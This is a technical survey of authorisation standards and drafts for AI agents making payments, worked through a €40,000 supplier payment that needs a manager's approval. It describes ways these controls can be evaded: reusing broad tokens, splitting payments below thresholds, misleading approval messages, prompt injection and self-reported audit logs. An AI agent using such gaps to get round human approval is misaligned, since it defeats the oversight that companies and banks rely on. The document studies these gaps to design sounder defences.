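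The text on the manager's phone needs as much care as the choice of manager. CIBA has an optional "binding_message" field for a short text that appears on both devices, so the user can see that both belong to the same transaction. Some deployments also use it to explain the request. ConnectID (2026), for example, requires a readable statement of purpose there when a service asks for identity attributes. In Auth0's sample code, the agent's application writes the message. The message does not limit what the token permits, so an agent could display "Pay €4,000 to our usual supplier" and receive a token that covers any payment. The manager can see what the token will permit if the authorisation server uses the same structured details for both the approval screen and the token.

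The OpenID Foundation's *Financial-grade API*, a stricter draft profile of CIBA for higher-risk services, requires signed requests, partly so that the server can keep them for audits. It prohibits push mode. It also requires either a binding message or a request specific enough to identify the transaction without one. The profile limits the lifetime of a signed request to 60 minutes, so a company that plans to wait four hours for an answer should check how its server treats one that arrives after the first hour.

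The profile also warns that an attacker who knows people's phone numbers could send unsolicited prompts to large numbers of devices. The available defences don't suit remote approval well. CIBA's optional user code is a secret that the person gives to the client each time, and the client must not store it, so a manager would have to contact the agent before each request. Comparing a code shown on two devices helps little if the manager never sees the agent's screen, but the company could also display that code beside the invoice in its payment queue.

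Combining CIBA with structured details, as Lodderstedt and colleagues permit, can cause another problem. CIBA requires a server to ignore request parameters it does not recognise, so a server without support for "authorization_details" would drop the description of the €40,000 payment, ask the manager about something vaguer and issue a token without the limit. Before sending the request, the agent's software should check which types of authorization details the server advertises. The payment service should also refuse a large payment if the token lacks the details, because that check works even when the agent's software is faulty.

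### Recording who acts for whom

If the invoice agent passes the transfer to another program, the bank may still need to know that the clerk started the work. Token Exchange, which the IETF published as RFC 8693 in January 2020, can carry this information.

1. The program sends the authorisation server a "subject_token", which represents the clerk. It can add an "actor_token", which represents the program that will act.
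2. The server validates both and decides, under its own policy, what to issue.
3. The new token names the clerk as its subject and, if the server chooses to record delegation, the program in a field called "act".

These names help the decision point apply two parts of the manufacturer's rule. The rule covers payments made at an agent's request, so the bank must be able to tell the agent from the clerk. It also bars the clerk from approving, which the decision point can check by comparing the token's subject with the approver. Because the server may leave out the actor, a company that relies on this field needs the bank to commit to always including it.

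Token Exchange has no field for an approver. If the manager were entered as the actor, the log would wrongly show that the manager made the payment. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for preserving and checking longer chains of actors, but an approver who never handles the payment does not belong in such a chain.

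A company can also use an exchange to obtain a narrower token. The agent might trade its general payment token for one that works only at a single service. Jones and colleagues explain that the exchange normally leaves the original token valid, so the agent then holds both. The narrow token protects the account only if the bank refuses the general one for the same payment. Jones and colleagues also let each deployment decide whether the program must authenticate itself during an exchange. If it doesn't have to, anyone who steals a token can trade it for others.

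### Carrying the details through the bank's own systems

After the bank accepts a payment request, several internal services may handle it, including a fraud check and a ledger. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) describes a signed token that accompanies one request through such a chain of services. The document is an Internet-Draft of the OAuth working group, last revised on 30 July 2026. By early September the group had reached consensus on it and was aiming to send it to the IETF's steering group in December 2026. The revision expires on 31 January 2027 unless a newer one replaces it.

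1. The agent calls the bank's public payment service with an access token.
2. The payment service sends that token and the details of the request to the bank's transaction token service.
3. The token service returns a signed token that contains a transaction identifier, the subject, the purpose and a set of fixed details called "tctx".
4. Each internal service checks the signature, the expiry time and the organisation for which the token is valid, then passes the token on unchanged.

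For the supplier payment, the fixed details would include the amount and both accounts. If an attacker took over the fraud-check service and changed €40,000 to €400,000, the signature check at the ledger would fail. The tokens last minutes or less, and the draft's example uses six minutes. The token service is not allowed to issue refresh tokens with them.

A transaction token is valid only within one trust domain, here the bank's own systems, so the manufacturer cannot create one and present it to the bank. The token also does not prove that a person took part, because a scheduled job can obtain one on a user's behalf with unsigned data that names the user. The token service must authenticate the job and check that it may make the request, but the user does not have to do anything.

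The draft defines no field for an approver. The bank could add the manager's identity and the time of approval, but recipients must ignore fields they do not understand. An internal service that had not been updated to read the new fields would process the payment without checking for approval, so the bank should check before the payment enters the chain. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes an extension that records changes of agent along the chain. Several other new drafts also deal with individual transactions, including the IETF's *Txn Challenge* (2026).

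### The €40,000 payment from request to transfer

If the bank's authorisation server supports CIBA and structured details, and holds the manufacturer's list of finance managers, the payment can go through as follows.

1. The agent asks the company's decision point about the invoice. The decision point looks up the supplier and the day's total in the company's own records, determines that the payment needs one approver and selects an eligible manager.
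2. The agent's software sends a signed CIBA request to the bank. Its main fields are these.

| Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| "scope" | openid | CIBA requires this value; the structured details describe the payment |
| "login_hint" | The manager's user name at the bank | Identifies the person to ask |
| "authorization_details" | The object shown earlier | Fixes the amount, payee, accounts and invoice |
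| "binding_message" | PAY-7Q4K | Matches the entry in the company's payment queue |
| "requested_expiry" | 14400 | Asks for a limit of four hours, in seconds |

3. The bank's server validates the object. It also checks that the manager may approve payments from this account and is not the clerk. No OAuth standard defines this second check, so the bank and the company have to agree on it.
4. The server sends a prompt to the manager's phone and displays the payment from the structured details. The policy also requires the manager to see the invoice and recent payments to the supplier. The bank may not have these, so the manager opens the entry in the company's queue.
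5. The manager authenticates and agrees. When the agent next asks for the result, the server issues an access token without a refresh token.

| Field in the access token | Value |
|---|---|
| "sub" | The manager |
| "client_id" | The invoice agent |
| "aud" | The bank's payment service |
| "exp" | Five minutes after issue |
| "txn" | A unique identifier for this payment |
| "authorization_details" | The same object that the manager saw |

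6. The agent sends the payment order with the token. The payment service compares every field of the order with the token, confirms that nobody has used the identifier before and makes the payment.
7. If the bank uses transaction tokens, the payment service obtains one with the same amount and accounts for its internal systems.

If the agent changes the amount or the payee's account after step 5, the comparison in step 6 fails. If the company requires a delegation receipt, the receipt still needs a separate check.

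The token in this example names the manager as its subject, because CIBA issues tokens for the person who authenticates. The bank's log would then show an agent paying on the manager's authority and would not identify the clerk. The bank could add a custom field to identify the clerk. Alternatively, the agent could present the clerk's ordinary token for access and the manager's token as proof of approval, and the payment service could require both. The second design is easier to audit because it keeps access and approval separate, but the bank has to define how an agent sends two tokens with one request.

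### When a token outlasts the approval

The manufacturer's policy ends an approval as soon as the payee's account changes, but this does not change the token already issued. Suppose the manager approves the payment at 10:00 and the company discovers at 10:02 that the supplier's account details are fraudulent. If the payment service checks only the token's signature and expiry time, it will accept the payment until 10:05. With a one-hour token, the risk would continue until 11:00. A refresh token could extend it further. Fernandez and colleagues allow the server to issue one with the access token, and their sample response includes one.

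The bank can close most of this gap if the payment service checks the token through introspection just before it pays. The authorisation server can then report that the token is no longer active, if the company has told it to revoke the token. Short token lifetimes limit the damage if the revocation message arrives late, but a token may expire while the approval is still valid under the company's 24-hour rule. CIBA's request identifier works only once, so in that case the agent must start a new request unless the bank has built a way to issue another token under the recorded approval.

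A token for "€40,000 to this supplier for invoice 2026-1187" does not by itself limit the agent to making that payment once. If the connection fails after the bank has paid, the agent may assume the payment failed and try again while the token is still valid. The payment service can prevent this by storing the transaction identifier and refusing any later request that uses it. Tulshibagwale and colleagues describe the same check for transaction tokens, but add that it may not be feasible where several copies of a service run without shared records.

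The timing of that record also matters. If the service marks the token as used and then crashes before paying, the supplier goes unpaid. If it pays first and crashes before recording the use, the supplier may be paid twice. Zhu and Wang propose single-use permits that the system rechecks and uses up as the action takes effect. In their tests, the model accepted all 20 legitimate sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. A bank could apply the idea by recording the payment and the used identifier in one database transaction, so that both are saved or neither is.

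The agent can bypass all of these precautions with its ordinary token if the payment service still accepts "payments.create" for €40,000. The bank could refuse the general scope above €10,000, but it would still let through the four payments of €9,500, because the company, not the bank, keeps the running total. It is safer to give the agent no general payment scope, so that every payment needs its own token. Before issuing one, the authorisation server queries the company's decision point to check whether a manager must approve the payment.

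### Authorisation in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between agents and tools. The manufacturer might run an MCP server that offers a "pay supplier" tool and calls the bank when the agent uses it. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* explains how the 28 July 2026 version handles access. That version adds six refinements to MCP's existing use of OAuth 2.1. In OAuth's terms, the agent's MCP software is the client and the MCP server is the resource server.

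1. The client reads the MCP server's published metadata to find out which authorisation server is responsible for it.
2. The client obtains a token from that authorisation server through an OAuth flow. If the response names its issuer, the client must check the name.
3. The client calls the tool with the token.
4. If the token lacks a scope that the tool needs, the client returns to the authorisation server and requests it.

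MCP calls the last step "step-up authorisation". It differs from the step-up authentication that Bertocci and Campbell define because the client asks for wider access instead of a fresh login. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the client should keep the scopes it requested earlier when it asks for more. An agent that began with "invoices.read" and later needs "payments.create" would request both. This prevents a long task from losing access halfway through, but the agent's authority grows as the task goes on. For an approved payment, the client would do better to use a separate short-lived token for that call only.

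Under the mandatory refinements, a client that registers itself automatically must check the issuer, state whether it is a web application or one installed on a device, and not reuse credentials from one authorisation server at another. The version also gives guidance on refresh tokens so that agents can continue after the user has left. None of the six refinements deals with a person confirming a tool call.

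The MCP specification has treated human confirmation mainly as a recommendation. Under its June 2025 version, a person should always be able to deny a tool call, and applications should show confirmation prompts. The general principles in that version are stricter. They require the application hosting the agent to obtain the user's consent before invoking any tool, although, according to the specification, the protocol itself cannot enforce this.

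An application that follows all of this advice still requests approval from its own user, who is the clerk in the payment case. The application doesn't send the clerk's approval to the MCP server, which receives an ordinary tool call with an ordinary token. For the €40,000 payment, the MCP server would have to require the manager's token, or request the approval from the company's decision point, before calling the bank.

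## Draft protocols that add human approval for agents

Several Internet-Drafts propose ways to send a person's approval or refusal to the component that can stop a payment. This section applies each draft to the €40,000 payment to show who asks the manager, who records the answer and who issues the permission.

### Confirmation in the agent's window

The Agent Identity Management System (AIMS) is a model that combines existing standards for identifying, authenticating, authorising and monitoring agents. Kasselman and colleagues describe it in a draft that the IETF's workload identity group, WIMSE, adopted. The July 2026 text, the last before adoption, has a short section called "Human in the Loop" that covers two situations.

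In the first protocol, if an agent requests access and the authorisation server concludes that the user must explicitly confirm it, the server should refuse the request or obtain the user's additional authorisation. The agent can use Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) for this, so the user answers on a phone and the agent never handles their credentials.

In the second approach, the agent's own software asks a person for approval. The agent must still tie the person's click to a grant from the authorisation server, which makes the final decision. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that the agent turn the click into an OAuth event, such as a CIBA request, before it uses the protected service.

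The person may therefore answer twice, first in the agent's window and then on the phone, and only the second answer produces a token. For large payments, the manufacturer could drop the first question.

The tie to a grant is mandatory, but the section doesn't define what that tie consists of. One developer might tie the click to a grant for invoice 2026-1187 and another to a grant for "payments.create", and both could claim to comply. The manufacturer needs the click tied to a grant for the specific invoice.

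Under AIMS, the authorisation server both asks the person and issues the permission. Deployments must keep tamper-evident logs of authorisation decisions, but AIMS sets no format for an approval that an outsider could verify. It also leaves the format of policies out of scope, so deployments have to arrange privately how the rule about finance managers reaches the authorisation server. The section mentions only "the User", who in the payment case is the clerk.

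### Requesting a scope and waiting for an answer

Two unrelated proposals share the name AAuth. *AAuth* (Rosenberg and White, 2025) extends OAuth 2.1 for agents whose users may not have a browser at hand, such as customers who phone a support line. The agent collects personal details during the call, and the authorisation server issues a token only if those details match a customer. If the model gets one detail wrong, the combination will probably not match any customer.

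*AI Authorization (AAuth)*, an IETF meeting slide, raises a second problem, in which a long-running agent decides it needs a particular scope and has to wait for a person to approve it. For the supplier payment, the process would be as follows.

1. The agent authenticates to the authorisation server, requests a scope and gives a reason in plain language, such as "Pay invoice 2026-1187".
2. The server fetches a description of the scope from the bank's payment service and gives the agent a request code.
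3. The server contacts the manager, for example through an app or a chat. It displays the agent's reason and the description of the scope.
4. The manager logs in with more than one factor and agrees. The server ties the approval to the request code.
5. The agent, which has been polling the server, collects an access token.

Rosenberg and White's draft comes close to the manufacturer's arrangement. In its example of a funds transfer, a support employee must approve before the agent can obtain a more powerful token on the customer's behalf, so the approver and the user are different people. However, the draft has no field that identifies an eligible approver, and its detailed steps call the approver "the user".

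The manager also approves a scope, not a specific payment. In the draft's sample, the token lasts 15 minutes, and the agent could use it for other invoices in that time. The stated reason doesn't prevent this, because the agent wrote it and the server has to repeat it word for word without checking it. The sample request expires after ten minutes, but the manufacturer gives each manager four hours.

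The text is also unfinished. The part on personal details has a placeholder where the specification should be, and the polling example uses the parameters of an older OAuth flow for devices such as televisions. *AAuth* (White, 2025), an earlier version, used that flow as its model. Two developers working from the current text could easily build incompatible products.

### Policy code and a signed record of consent

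*AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the weakness of broad scopes by putting a small program in the OAuth request. The program is written in Rego, a language for access rules that policy engines such as Open Policy Agent can run. It goes in the "authorization_details" parameter, with the type "rego_policy". For the supplier payment, the code might look like this.

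```rego
package agent
allow {
  input.transaction.amount == 40000.0
  input.transaction.account == "DE02100100109307118603"
  input.transaction.invoice == "2026-1187"
}
```

1. The user signs in with their own identity provider, and the agent receives proof of that identity.
2. The agent sends the proof and the policy code to the bank's authorisation server.
3. The server replies that it needs the user's consent and supplies a link.
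4. The user opens the link, reads a description of what the agent may do and agrees.
5. The server signs a record of this consent and issues an access token that contains the record and a reference to the policy. The agent collects the token by polling.
6. The payment service validates the token and runs the policy against the actual payment.

The code can cover anything from one invoice to every payment up to €10,000. As with other structured requests, the agent proposes the content, so the company has to keep its approval rule in its own decision point, and the bank has to guard against repeated payments.

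*Agent Operation Authorization* (Liu, Zhu and Krishnan, 2026), an earlier draft by three of the same authors, gives the format of the consent record. The record holds the text on the screen, the user's action, the time and session details. In the draft's example, a user says "Add something cheap to cart on Nov 11 night". The agent turns this into a $50 limit that ends at 23:59, and the user confirms that version. In a dispute, the record can help establish whether the user's words, the agent's interpretation or the screen caused the mistake.

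The record is too incomplete for this purpose. The agent's request omits the user's original words and need not include a reference to them. The sample audit trail has no field for them either, so an auditor might see the $50 limit but not the user's word "cheap".

The authorisation server, not the user, signs the record, so the signature proves what the server recorded about the user. If the server displayed €4,000 while the code allowed €40,000, the record would show €4,000 but the bank would allow €40,000. As with CIBA prompts, the server should generate the screen text from what the bank will enforce and refuse any policy it can't describe accurately.

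The framework is also unclear about whether a policy can allow more than the token's scope does. Liu and colleagues give the policy precedence when a token has both, yet they call the scope an "outer boundary". If the scope allows only reading and the policy allows a payment, the first rule would permit the payment and the second would forbid it. The safe reading is that both the scope and the policy must permit the action.

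### Approval demanded by the service

In CIBA, the agent starts the approval request. Kasselman and colleagues concede that this doesn't work well when the need for confirmation arises in the middle of a task. For example, the invoice agent may not learn that a payment needs a manager's approval until the bank refuses it.

In *Assembly Required*, Jeff Lombardo, a co-author of the AIMS draft, describes a proposal to fill this gap. He says that *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge* (Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) reverses the order so that the service acts first.

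1. The agent sends the payment order, and the bank returns a signed challenge for that operation.
2. The agent passes the challenge to a client, which takes it to an authorisation server.
3. The authorisation server obtains the approval and issues an access token for that transaction.

The bank signs the challenge, so the agent can't change €40,000 to €4,000 undetected before the manager sees it. The bank must still query the company's decision point to know which payments to challenge, unless it requires approval for every payment.

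*CHEQ* (Rosenberg, White and Jennings, 2025) also lets the service demand approval, but it doesn't issue a new token. It is a companion to Rosenberg and White's AAuth and covers actions that the agent's existing token already allows. Its examples include a travel agent program that misreads a conversation and books business class, and a banking program that invents an account number. For the supplier payment, CHEQ would work as follows.

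1. The agent sends the payment order with its ordinary token.
2. The bank recognises the caller as an agent and finds that its rules require confirmation. It holds the order and returns three links, for confirming the payment, for retrieving its details and for collecting the result.
3. The agent passes the links to the user's application and keeps the one for the result.
4. The user logs in at a confirmation server, which the bank or a trusted third party may run.
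5. The confirmation server retrieves a description of the payment that the bank has signed, and displays it.
6. If the user accepts, the confirmation server adds its own signature and sends the description back to the bank.
7. The bank makes the payment, and the agent collects the result.

The agent never sends the order a second time, so it cannot change the amount or the account after the approval. There is no approval token for the agent to reuse, and the language model takes no part in the confirmation. For sensitive transfers, the agent can call a "transfer funds" function without any details and leave the user to enter the account numbers on the bank's page.

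CHEQ depends on the bank recognizing that an agent is calling, and Rosenberg and colleagues suggest checking the client identifier, network address or service account. If the agent logs in as the clerk, the bank may see a human customer and skip the confirmation. The confirmation links also go to the agent's user. For a manager to approve instead, the manufacturer would have to forward the links, and the bank would have to reject a confirmation from the clerk. The draft leaves the signature format undecided, although the signed description is the evidence of approval.

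### A server that represents the person

The other AAuth is a separate protocol by Dick Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard. *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) gives every running agent its own identifier, such as "aauth:invoices@vendor.example", and its own signing key. An agent provider, which could be the software vendor, issues an agent token that links the identifier to the key. The agent signs each request with the key, so a thief can't use a stolen token without it.

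Hardt adds a person server, which represents the user and handles consent. Suppose the manufacturer runs one and the bank accepts its statements.

1. The agent sends the bank a signed request. Its agent token names the manufacturer's person server.
2. The bank returns a resource token, a signed statement of which agent wants which scope, addressed to that person server.
3. The agent forwards the resource token to the person server and can add a justification.
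4. If the person server needs an answer from somebody, it provides a link to its consent page, and the agent polls while it waits. The server may also contact the person directly, for example by push notification.
5. The person can question the agent through the server. The agent can explain, narrow its request or withdraw it, and Hardt recommends a limit of five rounds.
6. After the approval, the person server issues an auth token that identifies the user, confirms the user's consent to the scope and works only with the agent's key.
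7. The bank verifies the token and applies its own rules before it pays.

If the bank has its own policy server, which Hardt calls an access server, the person server obtains the user's consent and the access server issues the auth token. A bank can also skip the person server and ask the user for consent on its own page.

The exchange in step 5 would suit approvals that need judgement. Instead of refusing an invoice that seems odd, a manager could ask the agent why the supplier changed its bank account. The manager should still check with the supplier, because the agent's answer is not evidence. Hardt requires the server to treat that answer as untrusted input.

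In the arrangement with an access server, a resource token may expire before the manager decides, since it should last no more than five minutes. The agent must then obtain another and apply again. To avoid asking the manager twice, the person server should store earlier consent within a mission, which is a task description that the user has approved. But it records consent only by resource and scope, so if the scope is "payments.create", the manager's approval of one invoice would also match the next one. Hardt allows companion specifications to replace scope with something more detailed, and the manufacturer would need such a specification.

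Missions are meant for decisions that fixed rules can't cover. The agent proposes what it intends to do in ordinary language, the user approves it, and a hash fixes the approved text. The person server then evaluates later requests against the mission and its log. Hardt's draft lets the server pass this context to a decision-maker that may be "human or AI". The manufacturer bars software from approving payments, so it would have to configure its person server to send those decisions to a person. The bank couldn't assume that a person had approved the request behind every auth token.

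The person server can also approve or deny actions that involve no outside service, such as writing a file. The agent describes the action and the server replies "granted" or "denied", after asking the user if necessary. The server issues no token for these actions, so only the agent's own software can enforce a denial. A separate audit function lets the agent report what it has done, but the record is reliable only if the agent reports accurately.

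### Who asks, who records and who permits

| Draft | Who demands approval | Who asks the person | Who records the answer | What lets the payment proceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS (Kasselman and colleagues) | Authorisation server | Authorisation server | Deployment's audit logs, in no set format | Access token |
| AAuth (Rosenberg and White) | The agent, by requesting the scope | Authorisation server | Authorisation server, under a request code | Access token |
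| Framework by Liu and colleagues | Authorisation server | Authorisation server | Authorisation server, in a signed record | Access token and a policy check at the bank |
| Transaction challenge (Rosomakho and colleagues) | The bank's payment service | Authorisation server | Authorisation server, through the token it issues | Access token for one transaction |
| CHEQ (Rosenberg and colleagues) | The bank's payment service | Confirmation server | Confirmation server, in a signed description | The bank completes the order it held |
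| AAuth (Hardt) | Person server, access server or bank | Person server or bank | Person server | Auth token, or the bank's own decision |

The two designs in which the service requires approval fit a single payment best, because the bank has the final order when it decides what to show the manager. In designs where the agent has to request approval first, such as Rosenberg and White's, an agent with a general payment token could skip the request.

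The six designs mostly assume that a user consents to a request from the user's own agent. With any of them, the manufacturer would have to supply its own rules on who may approve and how many approvers a payment needs, and get whichever server requests the approval to apply those rules.

### New protocols or profiles of existing ones

The drafts differ on whether agents need a new protocol or a profile, a document that specifies how to use existing standards for a particular purpose.

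Kasselman and colleagues argue for a profile of existing standards. They write that many projects reinvent existing mechanisms in isolation, which duplicates work and produces systems that can't interoperate. Lombardo similarly says "we don't have a standards gap. We have an assembly gap." On this view, an agent is a workload like any other running software, and the industry already knows how to give workloads identities, credentials and permissions.

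Hardt replies that OAuth assumes developers know in advance which services their software will call. A client identifier issued by one authorisation server is not valid at another. This was tolerable when developers could register with each service by hand. Agents find services while they work, cross organisational boundaries and need decisions long after the user has started them. Hardt acknowledges that companies already have cryptographic identities for workloads but says these work only within one enterprise's trust domain.

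OAuth is already changing so that clients don't have to register beforehand. Kasselman and colleagues cite a working-group draft, Client ID Metadata Documents, that lets a client publish its own description at a web address and use that address as its identifier. For access across organisations, they propose chains of grants between authorisation servers. Those servers have to trust one another, whereas Hardt's simplest mode needs only a service that can verify the agent's signature.

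The two camps largely agree about the problem of getting approval in the middle of a task. For most of its functions, AIMS relies on standards that companies already use, but Lombardo lists this kind of approval as a gap, and the transaction challenge that addresses it is a new draft. The case for combining existing standards is therefore weakest for human approval.

Liu and colleagues also describe their framework as a profile that defines no new mechanisms. The framework document itself defines none, but four of the framework's six components are companion drafts written alongside it, including ones for policy code (draft-liu-oauth-rego-policy) and consent records (draft-liu-oauth-authorization-evidence). A bank that adopted the framework would have to implement the companion drafts too.

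*Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares agent scenarios with OAuth 2.0 and its common extensions and finds "fundamental mismatches". The finding supports Hardt's description of the problem more than the remedy, since an extension could close some of the gaps.

Extending OAuth is the better fit here because the manufacturer has a contract with its bank, its agent calls a payment service that everyone knew about in advance, and the bank already runs OAuth servers. Hardt's design is more useful for an agent that must deal with a service it has never contacted.

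The drafts also differ in how much weight a developer can put on them.

| Draft | Version and date | Standing in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AIMS (Kasselman and colleagues) | draft-ietf-wimse-aims, which replaced draft-klrc-aiagent-auth-03 of July 2026 | Working-group draft |
| AAuth (Hardt) | -10, August 2026 | Individual draft; lapses on 7 February 2027 unless renewed |
| AAuth (Rosenberg and White) | -01, October 2025 | Individual draft; lapsed in April 2026 |
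| CHEQ (Rosenberg and colleagues) | -00, October 2025 | Individual draft; lapsed in April 2026 |
| Integration framework (Liu and colleagues) | -00, July 2026 | Individual draft; lapses on 7 January 2027 unless renewed |
| Agent Operation Authorization (Liu and colleagues) | -01, February 2026 | Individual draft; this version's expiry date was 31 August 2026 |
| Transaction challenge (Rosomakho and colleagues) | -00, June 2026 | Individual draft; this version expires on 27 December 2026 |

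Flanagan (2026), in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, reports that Hardt's proposal is now also an input to work outside the IETF, in the OpenID Foundation, though that does not make it a foundation specification. The text is still changing. In April 2026, Hardt relied on a separate document to define the protocol's main response header, but the August version includes the definition. A company that tries the protocol should therefore record which version its agent, person server and bank each support.

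## Signed receipts for delegations and for single approvals

When an authorisation server records a manager's approval, anyone who relies on the record has to trust that server. A signed receipt reduces this dependence because the person signs with a private key that the server does not hold. Two drafts use such signatures for different decisions. Under Nelson's Delegation Receipt Protocol, the clerk signs a list of the kinds of work the agent may do. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) defines the EMILIA Protocol, under which the manager signs one payment of €40,000.

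### What the clerk signs

Before the agent starts work, the vendor shows the clerk its instructions for the agent, along with a proposed scope, a list of prohibitions and a time limit. The clerk reviews them and signs. The receipt for the payment agent might look like this, with its keys, identifiers and signature left out.

```json
{
  "scope": {
    "allowedActions": [
      {"operation": "read", "resource": "invoices"},
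      {"operation": "write", "resource": "supplier-payments"}
    ],
    "deniedActions": [
      {"operation": "write", "resource": "supplier-details"}
    ]
  },
  "boundaries": ["deny:delete:*", "deny:write:supplier-details"],
  "timeWindow": {
    "notBefore": "2026-12-07T08:00:00Z",
    "notAfter": "2026-12-11T18:00:00Z"
  },
  "operatorInstructionsHash": "sha256:..."
}
```

The agent must not take any action that isn't listed in the "allowedActions" field, and entries under "deniedActions" override that list. Nelson bars natural language from these fields because software can't reliably work out what an entry such as "manage email" permits.

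The "boundaries" field lists prohibitions that the vendor cannot waive, even in later instructions to the agent. Every receipt must contain at least one prohibition. Nelson recommends denying all writing, deleting and executing by default except where the allowlist permits it, but the format cannot express that exception. Nelson's sample receipt allows an agent to write to a calendar but also contains the boundary "deny:write:*". Under the draft's pseudocode, the boundary overrides the permission, so the agent can't write to the calendar. The same default would stop the payment agent from paying anyone, so the manufacturer should list specific prohibitions instead.

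The receipt can't enforce the €10,000 threshold either. An allowlist entry may include a "constraints" object, where a company could put a maximum amount, but none of the protocol's checks use it. The company could define small and large payments as separate resources and allow only the small ones, but another component would then have to sort every payment correctly.

The clerk also signs a hash of the vendor's instructions. Before each action, the verifier hashes the current instructions and refuses the action if the two hashes differ. If the vendor changes the instructions, whether to favour suppliers that offer early-payment discounts or only to correct a spelling mistake, the agent has to stop until the clerk signs a new receipt.

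This comparison is only as reliable as the text the verifier receives, and the vendor runs the software that supplies that text. A dishonest vendor could give the old instructions to the verifier and new ones to the agent. To prevent this, Nelson proposes running the agent in protected hardware that measures the software, while the operating system's kernel blocks anything outside the receipt. The only implementation Nelson lists is an alpha-stage prototype that still uses a software substitute for the hardware measurement.

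Users often can't say in advance what an agent will need. Nelson therefore suggests first running the agent in a sandbox with mock data and drafting the allowlist from the operations it attempts. The clerk then reviews a plain-language summary. The drafted scope denies payments by default, so the clerk would have to remove that denial for a payment agent. A "guided mode" skips the manual review, and the resulting receipt reflects what the agent did in the test more than what the clerk decided.

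### The log entry

The vendor may not start the agent until an append-only log has confirmed that it holds the signed receipt. The log entry contains:

- the hash of the receipt
- the hash of the previous entry
- a sequence number
- a hash of the submitter's public key
- a timestamp from a time-stamping authority

The timestamp shows when the log received the receipt and doesn't depend on the vendor's clock. Because each entry includes the hash of the one before it, nobody can insert, change or remove an earlier entry without breaking the chain. The chain doesn't show whether the log's operator has dropped the newest entries or shows different versions to different readers. Nelson recommends catching both problems by submitting the log's current state to a second log that independent parties monitor.

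The agent's actions go into a similar chained log, which must include refusals. A series of refused requests for unfamiliar kinds of action can be an early sign of prompt injection.

### The fifteen checks

The verifier can run up to fifteen checks before each action. They serve five purposes.

| Purpose | Checks | What the verifier tests |
|---|---|---|
| Is the receipt valid? | 1, 2, 3 | Whether anyone has revoked it, whether its signature is correct and whether its time window is open |
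| Does it permit this action? | 4, 5, 6 | The allowlist, the prohibitions and, if the agent will run a program, the program's hash |
| Has the vendor's setup changed? | 7, 8, 11 | The instructions, the model and the descriptions of the available tools |
| Is something wrong with this session or request? | 9, 10, 12, 13 | The risk score, reuse of the receipt, altered tool output and the source of the instruction |
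| Does the authority behind the receipt still hold? | 14, 15 | For a sub-agent, the limits of the parent receipt; for the user, any change of role |

In the pseudocode, only checks 1 to 5, 7 and 10 run for every action. The others apply to certain actions or need optional data, so two receipts that both pass may have gone through different sets of checks.

Check 2 verifies the signature with the public key inside the receipt. An attacker could therefore pass the check by signing a receipt with a new key, unless the verifier has a reliable record of which key belongs to the clerk.

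Nelson calls check 13 the primary defence against prompt injection. It blocks an action if the instruction behind it came from a source the user did not list as trusted, such as a retrieved document. The verifier skips this check if the action has no source label, so the manufacturer should require the label and have software outside the language model assign it.

Check 15 compares the clerk's current roles and permissions with a hash of those the clerk held when signing. By default, a difference only produces a warning, and the action goes ahead. If the clerk moves from accounts to marketing on Tuesday, the agent can keep paying suppliers until Friday. The manufacturer can prevent this by setting the check to block the action.

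### Narrower authority for sub-agents

Suppose the payment agent hands a transfer in dollars to a foreign-currency agent. The payment agent can issue a sub-receipt without asking the clerk, because the clerk has already authorised the work. Check 14 requires the sub-receipt to satisfy these conditions:

- its allowlist covers fewer actions than the parent's and nothing outside it
- it keeps every entry in the parent's "deniedActions"
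- its time window lies within the parent's
- the chain of hand-offs is no longer than the limit, for which Nelson recommends three

An agent can't delegate all of its authority, even briefly. If the clerk's receipt allowed only one action, the payment agent couldn't delegate at all, because the only narrower scope would be empty. A company that expects agents to delegate should divide the resource into parts, such as domestic and foreign payments.

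The check doesn't compare the "boundaries" of the two receipts, so a prohibition listed only there can be lost at the first hand-off, even though the vendor is never supposed to be able to waive it. The sample receipt above avoids this by also listing "supplier-details" under "deniedActions".

The link between the two receipts also has two problems. According to Nelson's text, the payment agent signs the link with its own key, but the pseudocode verifies the signature with the clerk's public key from the parent receipt, so a correctly signed link would fail verification. The signature is also optional, and without it the check doesn't show that the payment agent issued the sub-receipt.

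### Micro-receipts

If an action fails check 4 because it isn't on the allowlist, the agent may ask the user for a micro-receipt, a delegation receipt that covers only that action. For example, the payment agent might discover that the company has paid an invoice twice and need to request a refund, which the clerk's receipt doesn't cover.

1. The verifier refuses the refund request.
2. The agent pauses and asks the clerk for a micro-receipt.
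3. The clerk signs one that covers this refund request and refers to the original receipt's hash.
4. The log records the micro-receipt.
5. The agent tries again with the micro-receipt, and the verifier runs its checks.

The draft doesn't specify which field should hold the reference to the original receipt. A developer might choose "parentReceiptId", which already exists for sub-agents, but the verifier would then reject every micro-receipt. This is because check 14 rejects any action outside the parent's scope, and every micro-receipt is for such an action. The reference could instead go in the "metadata" field, which the signature also covers.

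A vendor could also send the clerk so many requests that the clerk stops reading them. Nelson recommends a minimum interval between requests.

### Calculating session risk

A receipt can't reflect what happens after it is signed, such as the agent reading a malicious invoice. Nelson therefore adds a trust score for each session, which starts at 100. Detected anomalies lower the score, and each clean action raises it by 0.01, up to 100.

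Each action also gets a raw risk score, which adds up points for warning signs.

| Warning sign | Points |
|---|---|
| Text that resembles a prompt injection | 40 |
| A pattern like a credit card or US social security number | 35 |
| Sensitive data going to an external domain | 30 |
| More than ten actions of one type within a minute | 25 |
| First use of an external domain | 15 |
| More than 50 actions in the session | 15 |

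The draft lists several others. Let *r* be the raw score and *t* the trust score. The final score *f* is:

- *f* = *r* if *t* ≥ 30
- *f* = *r* × (1 + (100 − *t*) / 100) if *t* < 30

By default, the verifier requires approval for actions with a final score of at least 40 and blocks those with a score of at least 70. If trust falls below 10, it blocks everything.

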